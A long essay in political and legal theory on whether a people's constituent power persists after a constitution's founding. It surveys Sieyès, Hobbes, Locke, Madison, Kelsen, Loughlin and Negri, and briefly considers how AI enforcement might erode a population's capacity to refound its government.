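# Constituent power after the founding: permanent popular activity or a one-time event

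## What constituent power is, and what might happen to it after a founding

Constituent power is the power to make or replace a constitution. Since the late eighteenth century, most writers who use the term have assigned that power to the people of a country. They reason that a constitution deserves obedience because those who live under it made it, or at least because its drafters acted in their name. In *Constituent Power* (2024), the legal theorist Martin Loughlin traces the idea to the same period as the modern written constitution. This timing makes sense, because nobody needed a theory of who may write a constitution until there were constitutions to write.

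The counterpart of constituent power is constituted power, meaning any office or body that holds its authority from a constitution, such as a legislature, a court, an army or a police force. A parliament, for example, may levy taxes because the constitution, rather than the parliament itself, gives it that job. Lawyers and philosophers have disputed for more than two centuries what happens to constituent power once these institutions are operating.

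### Sieyès and the nation that makes the constitution

The classic statement of constituent power comes from Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès (1748–1836), a French clergyman who became a leading figure of the Revolution. In 1788 Louis XVI, short of money, agreed to summon the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobility and everyone else (the Third Estate) that had last met in 1614. A quarrel broke out over how it should vote, because if each order had one vote, the two privileged orders could always outvote the third. Sieyès replied in January 1789 with a pamphlet, *What is the third estate?*, which sold 30,000 copies in three weeks, according to Columbia College's *The French Revolution*.

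Sieyès asked who had the right to settle a dispute about the constitution itself, and answered with an account in three stages. First, isolated individuals decide to unite, and by that fact alone they are a nation. They then form a common will and agree on what the public needs. Eventually they become too many and too spread out to manage their affairs together, so they entrust a few of their number with the portion of the common will that government requires. These delegates hold their power in trust and cannot change the terms of the trust, which are the constitution. The constitution organises and limits the government, but the nation existed before it and is not subject to it.

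Sieyès also argued that a nation could not submit to a constitution even if it wished to. No earlier authority existed that could have fixed its form, and it could not bind itself, because a contract with oneself has the same party on both sides, and that party can always release itself. He also warned that a tyrant who succeeded for a moment could bind a people with procedural rules until it would "lose the ability to express its own will".

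Sieyès therefore distinguished ordinary representatives, who govern under the constitution, from extraordinary representatives, who are chosen for one task and a limited time. Extraordinary representatives may decide on the constitution as freely as the nation could if it were small enough to meet. The constituent assembly, a body separate from the ordinary legislature that a country calls to write a new constitution, developed from this idea. Sieyès wanted France's 40,000 parishes to elect one in stages. Instead, on 17 June 1789, the deputies of the Third Estate declared themselves the National Assembly without a fresh election.

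Sieyès placed natural law above the nation, so the nation was not all-powerful. He was also wary of the word "sovereignty". In her introduction to Colón-Ríos, Hausteiner and colleagues' *Constituent power and its institutions* (2021), Lucia Rubinelli explains that he associated sovereignty with an absolute power that any holder, including the people, could abuse. Constituent power had the narrower task of setting up a limited government. In *Constituent Power*, the political theorist Andreas Kalyvas makes a related contrast between two ideas of the sovereign. In the older one, which Jean Bodin set out in 1576, the sovereign gives commands and takes none. In the other, the sovereign people are, as Kalyvas puts it, a lawgiver and not a ruler.

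An old objection to the theory of constituent power is that "the people" cannot act. Joseph de Maistre, a conservative critic of the French Revolution, remarked that the people are a sovereign who cannot exercise their sovereignty, since only their representatives ever act. The jurist Hans Kelsen later argued that only legal rules unify a population, so it can hardly exist as a single actor before there are any. Verdugo (2023), in *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?*, makes both points and concludes that no unified people with one voice has ever written a constitution. That seems historically right, and it is most damaging to the more ambitious versions of the theory, above all the one that Carl Schmitt, the German jurist and Nazi, based on a cohesive people whose will a leader could interpret. A more modest version survives, which claims only that constitutions do get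 replaced and that large numbers of people sometimes take part. Verdugo concedes this but thinks the modest version loses the theory's moral appeal. Even so, it leaves room to ask whether constituent power outlasts a founding.

### Amending a constitution and replacing it

Most written constitutions include rules for changing them, typically harder to satisfy than the rules for ordinary laws, such as a legislative supermajority or a referendum. Amending a constitution means changing it under those rules, while refounding means replacing the basic political order. French jurists call the power to amend "derived" constituent power and the power to refound "original" constituent power. The first term is a little unfortunate, because the power to amend comes from the constitution and is therefore a constituted power like any other.

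Colombia's 1991 constitution allows amendment by referendum. In 2003 the Constitutional Court held that voters using that procedure may reform the constitution but not replace it, because they are acting as an organ of the existing order. The court later extended this reasoning to referendums that call a constituent assembly, if the constitution itself provides for them. Colón-Ríos, who wrote the collection's chapter on referendums, objects to that extension. He argues that a vote authorising an entirely new constitution is an act of constituent power, whether or not the existing constitution provides for it. On his view the test is how much changes, so a refounding can be legal.

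The line is not always sharp. Eva Marlene Hausteiner, another contributor, points to federations that annex territory, lose a member state or shift power between levels of government in ways their constitutions never provided for, yet keep the same constitution. She calls the force behind such changes "re-constituent" power.

### Five answers to what happens next

One view is that a successful founding uses up constituent power. The French statesman François Guizot told his colleagues in 1842 that the constitutional powers were the only lawful organs of national sovereignty, and that beyond them lay "nothing but usurpation and revolution" (quoted in Kalyvas). Verdugo, following the German jurist Dieter Grimm, attributes something similar to Sieyès, that constituent power disappears once the constitution is in force and only constituted powers act. This is hard to reconcile with Sieyès's pamphlet,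 where he wrote that whatever a nation decides, it "cannot lose the right to alter" its decisions. In *On Constituent Power*, Loughlin (2017) takes him to mean that the power remains.

The English philosopher John Locke is the main source for the view that constituent power sleeps after a founding. In his account, the people keep the power but cannot use it while government stands. They can use it again when rulers forfeit their authority, an event Locke called the dissolution of government. The metaphor of sleep is older and comes from Thomas Hobbes.

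Loughlin thinks that after a founding, constituent power passes into legal and constitutional development. A founding proclaims that citizens are equal but also divides them into rulers and ruled, and people go on fighting over what the proclamation requires. Those struggles continue the work of the founding inside the established order. Loughlin does not think the law ever absorbs the power completely, since politics would then lose its openness. Pasquale Pasquino, in his chapter of Colón-Ríos and colleagues, describes a modest legal version of this process. In 1996 Italy's Constitutional Court had to decide whether the Senate could vote out one member of the government and leave the rest in place, which the constitution did not settle. The judges ruled that it could, and so wrote what Pasquino calls a little extension of the fundamental law.

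Other writers think the power returns in episodes. Kalyvas locates it in periods of "extraordinary politics", when many citizens take part in deciding the constitution itself. Sheldon Wolin, an American political theorist, held that democracy itself exists only in brief, recurring ruptures. Verdugo traces a scheduled version to Thomas Jefferson, in which each generation holds a constituent assembly so that it is not ruled by earlier ones.

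Antonio Negri, the Italian Marxist philosopher, maintained that constituent power never stops. In a 2022 interview, which Lorey (2023) quotes at length in *Constituent Power. Toni Negri's Double Attentiveness*, he spoke of "continual constituent processes" and of a struggle that is always open. In *Insurgencies*, he granted that constituent power seems to exhaust itself after the moment of innovation, but dismissed this appearance as "mystification", in a passage highlighted in Posthegemony's blog post *substratum* (2008). On that reading, constituent power goes underground after a founding and keeps growing until it breaks out again.

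### Right, capacity and exercise

Schmitt does not fit neatly into any of the five. He held that constituent power stays "alongside and above the constitution" and may step in at any time. On his view the power lasts, but this leaves open whether it is active in ordinary times. At least three different things might last: the people's right to refound, their practical ability to do so, and their actual exercise of the power.

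The right, its exercise and the capacity to act on it all appear in Sieyès, though he did not set them side by side. He wrote that the community's right to will is inalienable and that only its exercise can pass to delegates. The tyrant he describes, with his web of procedures, threatens the capacity, because the people keep all their rights but have no means of acting on them.

Some of the disagreements shrink when the three are kept apart. Locke affirms a lasting right to replace the government. He need not claim that anyone is using it in a quiet decade, and his theory works better if nobody is. Negri holds that people exercise constituent power continually, and he has little interest in entitlements that a lawyer would recognise. Both could be correct about the same quiet decade, since the people could hold an unused right to replace their government while remaking, through work, cooperation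 and protest, the social relations on which any government rests. The two views conflict only if that everyday activity counts as making a constitution, as Negri thinks it does. A reader who doubts this can accept nearly all his observations and still say that constituent power, in the sense of replacing a political order, goes unused most of the time.

Other disagreements are real and would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Guizot and Locke disagree about the right. Guizot's warning to the chamber makes sense only if he believed the capacity still existed. Wolin and Negri disagree about exercise, which Wolin considers rare and short-lived.

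Capacity has had the least attention of the three, probably because writers could take it for granted. Rulers needed people to grow food, run offices, carry rifles and make arrests, so a population that withdrew its help in large enough numbers could usually make trouble for them. Advances in AI put that assumption in doubt. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the work people do. AI enforcement means policing, surveillance, administration or military force in which AI systems do most of what officials, police officers and soldiers do now. Neither would affect the right to refound, at least on Locke's or Sieyès's account, but they could leave a people with no means of enforcing it.

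### What the evidence can show

Right, capacity and exercise are different kinds of thing, so no single kind of evidence settles what happens to all three. Claims about right depend on argument, which can test whether a position is consistent. If Sieyès's point about contracts with oneself holds, for example, anyone who says that the founding uses up the right must give a reason other than the people's own promise. But his point is not evidence that any nation ever managed to act on the right it kept.

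A single case is enough to show that a standing constitution can be replaced outside its own rules. The Americans who adopted the federal constitution broke unlawfully with the Articles of Confederation, as Loughlin notes, and invoked the constituent power of the people to give the new document authority. Famous successes like this are a poor guide to how often such attempts fail. Verdugo also cautions that histories tend to romanticise the founding and leave out the people it excluded.

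Verdugo cites the legal scholar Mila Versteeg, who compared constitutions with public opinion in ninety countries and found that the two differ substantially on matters such as family values, reproductive rights and gender equality. This finding weakens the claim that constitutions generally record what the people want, though a particular constitution may still do so.

Forecasts are the weakest of the four, and the questions about AI depend heavily on them. Nobody has yet observed a country in which AI systems do nearly all the work and most of the enforcing. Forecasters can work out what would follow if, for instance, soldiers became unnecessary or strikes stopped costing anyone money, but they have to assume that those conditions will hold.

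## The argument that popular power sleeps while government stands

The comparison between a people and a sleeper comes from Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), who had no wish to encourage popular power. In *De Cive* (1642), he asked whether a people that elects a king for a limited time and then goes home still holds supreme power. He answered that they keep it if they fixed a day and a place to meet again before leaving, much as a king keeps his power while he is asleep. If they fixed no such meeting, in his view, they have given it away.

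### Hobbes's four cases

Hobbes argued that individuals who meet to set up a state, and who agree to accept what the majority decides, are already a democracy. They are a people, and count as one person, because their meeting can produce one will. That person still exists after they adjourn if they have set a date to meet again. Without a set date, factions may gather at different times and places, and nobody can say which gathering is the people. They are then only a crowd, to which Hobbes attributed no actions or rights. He added that the gaps between meetings must be too short for any danger to arise, or else the people must let someone exercise their power in the meantime.

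He then worked through four ways of electing a temporary monarch.

| What the people arranged | Who holds supreme power | Hobbes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No meeting after the monarch's death | The monarch, who may also choose his successor | A king without an heir who goes to sleep and never wakes |
| A fixed time and place to meet after his death | The people, while the monarch has only the use of it | A king who hands over the administration for the night and takes it back in the morning |
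| Fixed meetings during his term | The people, who may dismiss him early | A king who is awake and can recall his deputy at will |
| Meetings only when the monarch calls them | The monarch, at once and absolutely | A sleeper who can wake only if his deputy agrees |

In the last case, the monarch has promised to call an assembly. Hobbes thought this promise worthless, because the people stopped existing as a single party when they gave up the right to meet on their own, which left nobody to whom the monarch could owe anything. He therefore considered a people asleep, rather than dead, only if it could meet again without its ruler's permission.

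One can borrow from Hobbes the idea that supreme power may exist for long stretches without anyone using it, though he was not a democrat and did not use the term constituent power. Niesen (2020), in *Extinguishing the Burning Embers*, agrees with Rubinelli that recent histories are wrong to call him an early adopter. Kinch Hoekstra's *A lion in the house* (2006) argues against scholars who find the foundations of modern democracy in his writings.

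### Tuck's sleeping sovereign

Historian Richard Tuck's *The Sleeping Sovereign* builds on a distinction between sovereignty, which settles a society's fundamental laws, and government, which handles everything else, even decisions about war. Jean Bodin drew the distinction in 1566, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau applied it to democracy two centuries later. Rousseau told the citizens of Geneva that they were merchants and artisans, too busy to govern themselves as the ancients had. They could still decide the fundamentals, since such decisions are rare. Tuck thinks most modern states now work this way by default. A plebiscite or something similar ratifies constitutional law, and an elected assembly makes the ordinary laws while the sovereign people sleeps between plebiscites.

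In *L'assemblée ou le plébiscite ?* (2017), the historian Christopher Hamel doubts that the metaphor supports this argument. He points out that a sleeping king is still one natural person, who can wake and give an order at any moment. Hobbes himself contrasts the monarch, who can always act, with a people that has to hold meetings, a few articles earlier. Between meetings, the people cannot exercise its sovereignty. Hamel also objects that a sleeping people cannot watch those it has entrusted with power, who may abuse it, and that after years of inattention it will be poorly prepared to judge when it wakes. Rousseau, whom Tuck treats as the main heir of the idea, defended the citizens' right to watch over how the government applies the laws.

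The first objection seems right about Hobbes. A defender of Tuck could reply that a fixed calendar, or a rule that lets citizens call a vote, does some of what the king's body does, because it lets the people wake without anyone's permission. But officials run the calendar and count the votes, so the reply works only where somebody is watching them, which raises the second objection again.

Loughlin raised a related worry in the London Review of Books shortly before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. He asked how a dormant sovereign's will survives. He denied that the coming vote would be an awakening, because the government had called it at a time of its own choosing to manage a split in its party. That complaint is fair by Hobbes's test. Still, the voters went against the government's advice, which shows that choosing when to hold a vote does not guarantee rulers the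 result they want.

### Locke and the dissolution of government

In John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the people can act again without having arranged in advance to meet. Individuals first agree to form a society, and the society then sets up a legislature, so the society can outlive the legislature. Foreign conquest usually destroys both, but when a government fails from within, the community remains and can set up another.

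Locke sets out the core of the dormancy view in section 149. The legislature is the supreme power in a working commonwealth, but it holds that power in trust, to protect the people's lives, liberties and property. If it plainly betrays the trust, it forfeits the power, which returns to those who gave it. The community is thus always supreme in one sense, but Locke immediately adds that this power "can never take place till the government be dissolved".

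Locke applied this restriction even to the repair of unfair representation. Some English towns had shrunk to ruins and still sent members to Parliament. The *Second Treatise of Government* describes one with hardly more inhabitants than a shepherd, which had as many representatives as a populous county. Everyone agreed that this was absurd, but the people could not correct it, because they had "no power to act as long as the government stands". Locke left the correction to the king, who could use his discretion to summon members from the places that deserved them. This result is odd, because only the people may create a legislature, yet they must wait for an official to repair it.

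Much therefore depends on what dissolves a government. According to Locke, a prince can dissolve it by putting his own will in place of the laws, stopping the legislature from meeting or debating freely, changing the electors or the method of election without consent, or delivering the people to a foreign power. He can also do so by abandoning his duties so completely that nobody enforces the laws. In each case the legislature that the people set up has gone or no longer works. Locke adds breach of trust, which covers much more. Legislators breach their trust when they try to seize the people's property or make themselves masters of their lives, and a prince does so when he bribes representatives or fixes elections in advance.

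None of these except the abandonment of office requires the state to collapse. Dissolution in Locke's sense is a loss of authority, and it can happen while ministers remain in office and soldiers still obey them. Locke can therefore say that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. He writes that telling them to wait until their old legislature is gone would be telling them to become slaves first and look after their liberty later.

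Locke found the same reasoning in William Barclay, a royalist who defended absolute monarchy. Barclay wrote that subjects may never take up arms against their king while he remains king. But he allowed that a king could "un-king" himself by setting out to destroy his own people, as Nero reportedly planned to do at Rome, or by subjecting his kingdom to a foreign ruler. Power then returned to the people, as in an interregnum. Both men held that the people cannot use their power until the ruler forfeits his authority, but they disagreed about how much it takes to forfeit it.

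George Lawson, an English clergyman, had published a version of the theory in 1660, in *Politica Sacra et Civilis*. He adapted an older doctrine of Calvinist jurists, which Loughlin describes as a double sovereignty, with personal sovereignty in the ruler and real sovereignty in the people. Lawson defined real sovereignty as the power to set up, alter or abolish a form of government, and personal sovereignty as the power to rule under the existing form. He wrote after a civil war in which both king and Parliament had claimed supreme authority, and he argued that the power to remake the government belonged to the community that had created them both.

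The twentieth-century American philosopher John Rawls restated the view in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He took from Locke a distinction between the people's constituent power to establish a new regime and the ordinary power of officials and voters in day-to-day politics. On his account, the people exercise constituent power only when the existing regime has dissolved. Rawls thought some changes would amount to dissolution even if they followed every rule. If Americans used the amendment procedure to repeal the First Amendment and establish a state religion, he wrote, that would be constitutional breakdown or revolution, not a valid amendment. The difficulty remains in another form, because someone still has to decide which amendments go too far.

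### Who declares that a government has dissolved

Locke asked who should judge whether a ruler has broken his trust, and answered that "The people shall be judge". He reasoned that anyone who appoints a deputy must be able to decide whether the deputy has done the job. If a prince and some of his subjects disagree on an important matter that the law leaves doubtful, the proper umpire is the whole body of the people. If the prince refuses to accept that umpire, there is no judge on earth. Each injured party must then decide for himself, and the only appeal is "to heaven", by which Locke meant force.

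So nobody declares a dissolution in the way a court declares a marriage void. Individuals reach their own conclusions, and enough of them must reach the same one before anything happens. The obvious worry is that any malcontent could announce that the government had dissolved. Locke had several replies:

- People are slow to give up what they are used to. England had taken the crown from some of its kings, and each time it had come back to king, lords and commons.
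- They put up with serious mistakes and bad laws. Only "a long train of abuses" that reveals a settled design will rouse them, and hotheads who move earlier usually ruin themselves.
- Badly treated people will rebel whatever philosophers have taught them, even if the doctrine of the day makes kings the sons of Jupiter.
- Rulers who know that they can forfeit their power have a reason not to abuse it. Locke turned the word rebellion against them, since a rebel in the Latin sense is someone who brings back war, and a prince who rules by force does just that.

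These are mostly claims about how people behave, supported by a glance at English history, and they could turn out false. They are also hard to reconcile with the right to prevent tyranny. If people are slow to resist, a government has less to fear from malcontents, but the people are more likely to act too late. Locke observes that the prince controls the state's force, money and offices. He seems to have relied on luck to offset this advantage, since he says that an opportunity to resist "seldom delays long to offer itself". That was reasonable to believe about seventeenth-century kings, but AI enforcement is one reason it may not remain so.

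Even when everyone agrees that a government has fallen, someone must still act for the people. In July 1830, Parisians overthrew Charles X. The parliament elected under him then drafted and approved the new constitution without holding a referendum or electing a constituent assembly. Rubinelli's *Taming Sovereignty* (2016) recovers the protests of liberal jurists who thought the deputies had stolen the people's power. François Delarue argued that the people had recaptured their sovereignty and that the deputies wanted to reward them by making it disappear. Delarue had a case on Locke's principles. But Locke offers no procedure by which the people could have acted in place of the deputies, who were already organized as a parliament.

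### Sleeping or extinct

If people can use constituent power only after their government has dissolved, then while it functions, having that power seems little different from having lost it.

The two views differ over whether people have the right to replace a government that betrays its trust. If the people's power only sleeps, such a government loses its claim to obedience, and those who replace it are taking back what was theirs. A soldier who refuses to fire on them is not committing mutiny. If the founding used up the power, the same people are usurpers, at least until their new government has established itself. Two countries might differ in this respect for a century without any visible difference between them.

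We cannot show by argument alone that any particular people would be able to act. Hobbes's test is more useful here because we can check whether the people have a time and a place to assemble, and whether they need their ruler's consent to do so.

In *The Original Theory of Constitutionalism*, a review of Tuck's book, Grewal and Purdy (2018) apply a similar thought to the United States. They argue that the constitution claims its authority from popular sovereignty but almost closes it off by making amendment practically impossible. In their view, no way of interpreting the text avoids this problem. Hobbes might have called such a people dead. Locke could answer that they keep the right to remove a government that betrays them, however hard amendment becomes. Both could be right, since the people may have kept the right to refound their government but lost every lawful means of doing so. Their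 power to act outside the law would then depend on their numbers, their organisation and whether the army obeyed orders.

Negri rejects the choice between sleep and death, since he thinks constituent power never stops working.

### Madison's case for a long sleep

Some of the American founders wanted the people to remain politically active after the founding. James Wilson, in a speech that Kalyvas quotes, said that the people "may change constitutions whenever and however they please", and that they had this control in fact as well as in right. Jefferson wanted each generation to write its own constitution. He had also drafted a plan under which two of the three branches of government could together call a convention to alter the constitution or correct breaches of it.

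James Madison answered that plan in *Federalist* No. 49, published in February 1788. He conceded that the people are the only legitimate source of power and that a constitutional road to their decision should stay open for "great and extraordinary occasions", but he objected to using it often.

Madison opposed frequent appeals to the people partly because he thought they would weaken citizens' loyalty to their government. He argued that every government rests on opinion, and that people hold an opinion more firmly when they believe many others share it, and more firmly still when it is old. Each appeal to the people implies that something is wrong with the constitution, so frequent appeals would deprive it of the veneration that comes with age. Without that veneration, even the wisest and freest government might be unstable. Madison granted that a nation of philosophers could do without it,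 but he did not expect such a nation to exist. Stability also matters because people who expect the rules to change soon have less reason to keep them when they lose, so a constitution that is always open to replacement may be unable to protect anyone.

Madison also feared the passions that constitutional questions arouse. The state constitutions written during the Revolution had turned out well, but he thought the circumstances were unusual. A common danger had kept quarrels down, and people had trusted their leaders. He thought future conventions could not count on either, and that such experiments were too "ticklish" to repeat unnecessarily.

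Madison gave most weight to a third reason, that the legislature would probably win. Conventions would mostly have to settle disputes between the branches, and he expected the legislature to cause most of those disputes by grasping at power. Legislators were numerous and well known in their districts, and the influence that had won them their seats would also win them seats in the convention, where they would judge their own conduct. Even when the public turned against them, he expected the verdict to follow party passions rather than the public reason that he thought should control the government.

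Madison's argument is the best one for letting constituent power sleep, and it does not depend on denying the people's right. Madison had relied on that right himself, a few essays earlier, to excuse the Philadelphia convention for going beyond its instructions. Kalyvas sees in this a new order "repressing its own beginnings". That is a little harsh, because someone can consistently believe that a country should refound itself once, in an emergency, and then stop. But veneration protects whatever is in the constitution, and in 1788 that included slavery. Madison gives reasons against frequent conventions but much less guidance on how citizens should recognise when one is justified. His prediction that legislators would dominate conventions is also empirical, and a country could make that outcome less likely by barring legislators from standing.

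### Guizot and Kelsen on what lies outside the constitution

Locke and Madison both leave the people some power in reserve, but Guizot left them none. His warning to the French deputies about usurpation and revolution came in a debate over who should act as regent if the king died while his heir was a child. Some deputies doubted that an ordinary parliament could settle the matter, since it affected the constitution. Guizot replied, in effect, that there was no higher body to refer it to.

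This view has an obvious practical appeal, because a country in difficulty needs somebody with undisputed authority to decide. But Guizot's own regime came from the revolution of 1830, and it is hard to see how it had become legitimate on his principles. He might have said that success and time had made it legitimate, but then they could do the same for the revolution that removed him from office in 1848.

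The law professor Firmin Laferrière, a contemporary of Guizot, held a view closer to Locke's than to Guizot's. He does sound like Guizot when he writes, in a passage that Rubinelli translates, that constituent power belongs to the whole nation and "disappears after having achieved its task". But he also said that the nation exercises this power very rarely, at great historical turning points, to create or modify constitutions, which means that the power can return after it disappears.

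Hans Kelsen reached a conclusion like Guizot's by a purely theoretical route. As Loughlin explains, Kelsen began from David Hume's point that what ought to be cannot be derived solely from what is. A legal rule must therefore get its validity from another rule. A parking fine is valid because a by-law provides for it, the by-law because a statute authorises it, and the statute because Parliament or Congress followed the constitution. If one constitution replaced another under the old one's rules, the chain runs back to the earlier document. Eventually it reaches a first constitution that no earlier rule authorised. Kelsen held that lawyers simply presuppose a basic norm at this point, which is that people ought to obey that constitution. Who had the power to make it is a political question that legal science cannot answer.

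Kelsen's claim is narrower than Guizot's. Guizot told his colleagues that it would be wrong to look beyond the constitution, whereas Kelsen said only that a lawyer, as a lawyer, will find nothing there. He held that if a revolution succeeds and the population generally follows the new rules, lawyers will presuppose a new basic norm. His theory therefore gives no reason to think that the people have lost the right or the capacity to refound the constitutional order. But if he is right, a court or a president cannot draw legal authority directly from the people's constituent power, though such claims are common.

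### Loughlin's alternative to a popular will

Loughlin thinks Kelsen avoids the main question, because a legal order depends on political conditions that it cannot guarantee. He sorts theories of constituent power by the type of legal thought behind them. Normativists, including Kelsen and the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, treat law as a self-standing system of rules or values and consider the concept unnecessary. Dyzenhaus finds the authority of law in the moral qualities of legality and concludes that a founding decision by "the people" adds nothing. Decisionists, chiefly Schmitt, trace the constitution to an act of sovereign will. Loughlin calls his own approach relationalism.

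Loughlin reaches his view through a puzzle he takes from Rousseau. A crowd of strangers can agree on a constitution for the common good only if they already think of themselves as a people, but they become a people through the founding. Normativists avoid the puzzle by treating the founding people as a legal presupposition. Schmitt avoids it by assuming that the people were already united, and Loughlin warns that a leader who claims to embody such a unity will treat opponents as enemies. Loughlin concludes that no popular will stands behind the constitution, asleep or awake. Constituent power, he argues, exists in the relation between the ideal of a self-governing people and the institutions that claim to realise it. Because the two never match, the struggles that follow a founding have no natural end.

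On this account there is no sleeping popular power to wake, so Loughlin need not explain how a will survives between plebiscites or who declares a dissolution. In his view, none of the parliaments, presidents and constitutional courts that have claimed to speak as the people can justify that claim. He thinks the task of constituent power is to keep open the question of who speaks as the people.

Loughlin's account fits the way many constitutions change while their text stays the same, but it fits refounding less well. He accuses writers such as Negri of a "materialist fallacy", meaning that they reduce constituent power to the actual strength of a multitude. He is right that strength alone gives nobody authority, but a people needs strength when its rulers refuse to leave. A population could go on arguing about the meaning of its constitution, and even winning cases, long after it had lost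 any means of replacing the government. Locke at least makes clear, with his "appeal to heaven", that people might have to fight.

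## Negri's argument that constituent power never stops

Negri would probably have accepted Loughlin's description, except for the word "fallacy". He thought that constituent power is the actual strength of people acting together, a view he had reached among the factory workers of northern Italy in the 1960s. In *Insurgencies*, his main book on constitutions, published in Italian in 1992 and in English in 1999, he applied to constitutions what he had concluded about work among those workers.

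### Workers act first

Karl Marx described an economy in which some people own the factories and machines, and the rest live by selling their ability to work. The owners pay a wage, sell the product and keep the difference. Marxists call wealth invested this way capital, and often use the same word for the owners and managers who control it. Orthodox Marxists explained history mainly from the side of capital. In their account, owners invested, machines improved, crises followed, and workers reacted.

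In the early 1960s a group of Italian militants reversed this order. Their movement, workerism (*operaismo*), grew up around two journals, *Quaderni rossi* and *Classe operaia*, and Mario Tronti was among its leading theorists. As Çıdam (2012) explains in *A politics of love?*, they started from the premise that capital cannot exist without labour, but labour can create value without capital. They inferred that workers' struggles come first and that owners and governments respond to them. To explain why a firm had bought new machinery, for example, a workerist would first look at what its workers had been doing the year before.

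Events in Italy seemed to bear the workerists out. Assembly lines had brought thousands of workers together in places where a stoppage by a few could halt everyone. In the "Hot Autumn" of 1969, strikes and occupations swept the industrial north, centred on Fiat and Pirelli. Over the next decade, as Christodoulidis (2024) recounts in *Negri's Journey*, employers partly abandoned the big plants and moved some production abroad. Workerists saw this reorganisation as an answer to the strikes. The order of events fits this view, although higher oil prices and foreign competition would have pushed firms the same way. Even if the strikes did prompt the reorganisation, Italian factory workers had lost many of their new rights by the end of 1980, according to Çıdam.

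As the big factories declined, Negri looked for the struggle outside them. Tronti had already argued that the whole of society was coming to work like a factory. Negri concluded that students, the unemployed and women doing unpaid housework were, with industrial workers, part of a new "socialised worker". He also supported people who occupied houses or paid only part of their bills. His former comrade Sergio Bologna called his assertions "as emphatic as they are unconvincing". But Negri needed this wider definition of the worker for his later theory, because if people produce value everywhere, the conflict over who commands them also goes on everywhere.

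Negri also defended armed struggle against the state in these years. Police arrested him in April 1979 on charges of leading the Red Brigades, an armed group. He spent four years in prison before his trial, and prosecutors had dropped those charges by the time it began. He was released in 1983 because he had been elected to parliament, and he fled to France the day before the chamber voted on lifting his immunity. In prison he had written *The Savage Anomaly*, a book on the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, which Mezzadra describes in *Antonio Negri, 1933-2023* as partly a diary of the defeated struggles. He prepared *Insurgencies* during his exile in Paris.

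### Spinoza's two words for power

Latin has two words that English translates as "power". *Potentia* is the capacity of a person or group to do something, and *potestas* is the authority to command others. A choir has the *potentia* to sing a mass. Its conductor has *potestas* over the singers and can silence them, but that authority depends on their staying.

Spinoza (1632–1677) held that a person's natural right extends exactly as far as that person's power to act. In a letter of 1674 he said that he differed from Hobbes by leaving natural right intact inside the state. On Spinoza's view, the people in Hobbes's account who went home without fixing another meeting could not have given their power away. He also held that a ruler has a right over his subjects only as far as he can get them to obey.

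Negri identified constituent power with Spinoza's *potentia* and constituted power with his *potestas*. *Refiguring the multitude* explains that, on this reading, constituent power underpins and sustains every political order. Spinoza used the two words ambiguously, so the sharp contrast is largely Negri's own. An article in the French journal *Multitudes* (2026) makes a more serious criticism. Spinoza believed in a single substance, of which rulers and ruled are equally parts. Negri reduces that substance to the collective activity of its parts, and the article argues that this could bring back the division between friend and enemy that Spinoza had overcome. This is awkward for Negri because that division is central to Schmitt's politics. Pitts (2024), in *From the age of immanence to the autonomy of the political*, adds that Spinoza led Negri to read Marx too hopefully, as if a tendency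 beyond capitalism were already under way.

### From founding moment to absolute procedure

In Negri's view, jurists rightly described constituent power as an all-powerful source of constitutional rules, but then tried to limit it. Some treated it as the constitution's origin, an event of 1787 or 1789 that was over. Others turned it into a legal norm, which survives only as an amendment procedure or a standard for judges to apply. Still others assigned it to a representative body, the constituent assembly, which drafts a text and then dissolves. In each case, officials of the existing state ended up in charge of a power that was meant to stand above them.

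Negri called constituent power an "absolute procedure". By "procedure" he meant the activity of making and remaking political life, whatever it produces at a given time. He considered it absolute because nothing outside it sets its limits and no final constitution would complete it. He took the word "absolute" from Spinoza, who thought democracy the most absolute form of government because a whole people that rules itself leaves nobody outside to resist it. Negri meant an unlimited capacity that everyone shares, rather than the unlimited command of a dictator.

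He found the source of this capacity in living labour, Marx's term for human work as a present, creative activity. Past work is stored in machines and buildings, which in Marx's day produced nothing until people set them going. These people also have to cooperate. An owner first brings them together and imposes discipline, but as production comes to depend on their coordination, the owner's command increasingly seems external to it. *Continuous crisis*, Matthew Hyland's 2002 review of *Insurgencies*, quotes Negri's conclusion that capitalism itself "prepares the liberation of cooperation".

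Negri connected cooperation at work to making a constitution by arguing that modern law exists largely to organise labour. Marx had described how the rising owners of industry needed the state's force to regulate wages and lengthen the working day, and Negri went on to call law "a sort of average level of violence" in social relations. He had studied the link between labour and the constitution since 1964, when he wrote a long essay on it. Italy was a natural place to do so, since its constitution begins by declaring the republic "founded on labour". If he is right, when people change how they work together and who may give them orders, they are changing the political order, even if the constitution's text stays the same.

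For the same reason, Negri rejected the idea of a separate political sphere. Tronti had called in 1966 for "a new use for old institutions" and later sided with the Communist Party. Çıdam thinks *Insurgencies* permanently ruled out that approach, because it treats the independence of politics as a device for controlling living labour.

Negri calls the people who cooperate in this way the multitude, the many who act together without merging into one people. Lorey explains that Negri faulted even his heroes, Machiavelli, Spinoza and Marx, for assuming that the many had to become one before they could create anything. Negri also held that people already depend on one another, and so rejected the idea of separate individuals coming together for the first time to found a state. On this view, there is no moment before society at which constituent power could begin.

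A constitution halts this activity partly by treating the founding as the moment when everyone agreed and making that agreement the standard for later conduct. Hyland compares this to the sale of labour, where one moment also sets the standard for all the time that follows. Negri saw the same thinking in Alexander Hamilton, who modelled the American constitution on a business contract that binds indefinitely. Negri objected that people's present interests and strength should not be subordinate to a past moment.

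A constitution also has representatives act in the people's place. Sieyès had defended representation as a division of labour, in which most people are busy producing and so leave government to specialists. Negri agreed that representation works this way but did not think the division of labour justified it. He objected that the many go on making the country every day, while only their delegates count as acting politically.

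### One pattern in five revolutions

*Insurgencies* follows this conflict from Machiavelli's Italy through the English, American, French and Russian revolutions. In each, Negri finds that people bring down an old order through their work and fighting. Their new rulers depend on what they have done but must contain them to make the new order stable. The constitution records this compromise, and the conflict then resumes on changed terms. Hyland quotes Negri's definition of the constituent principle as a "continuity of crisis" between society's productive strength and the state's claim to legitimacy, so in Negri's view politics never really settles into a normal state.

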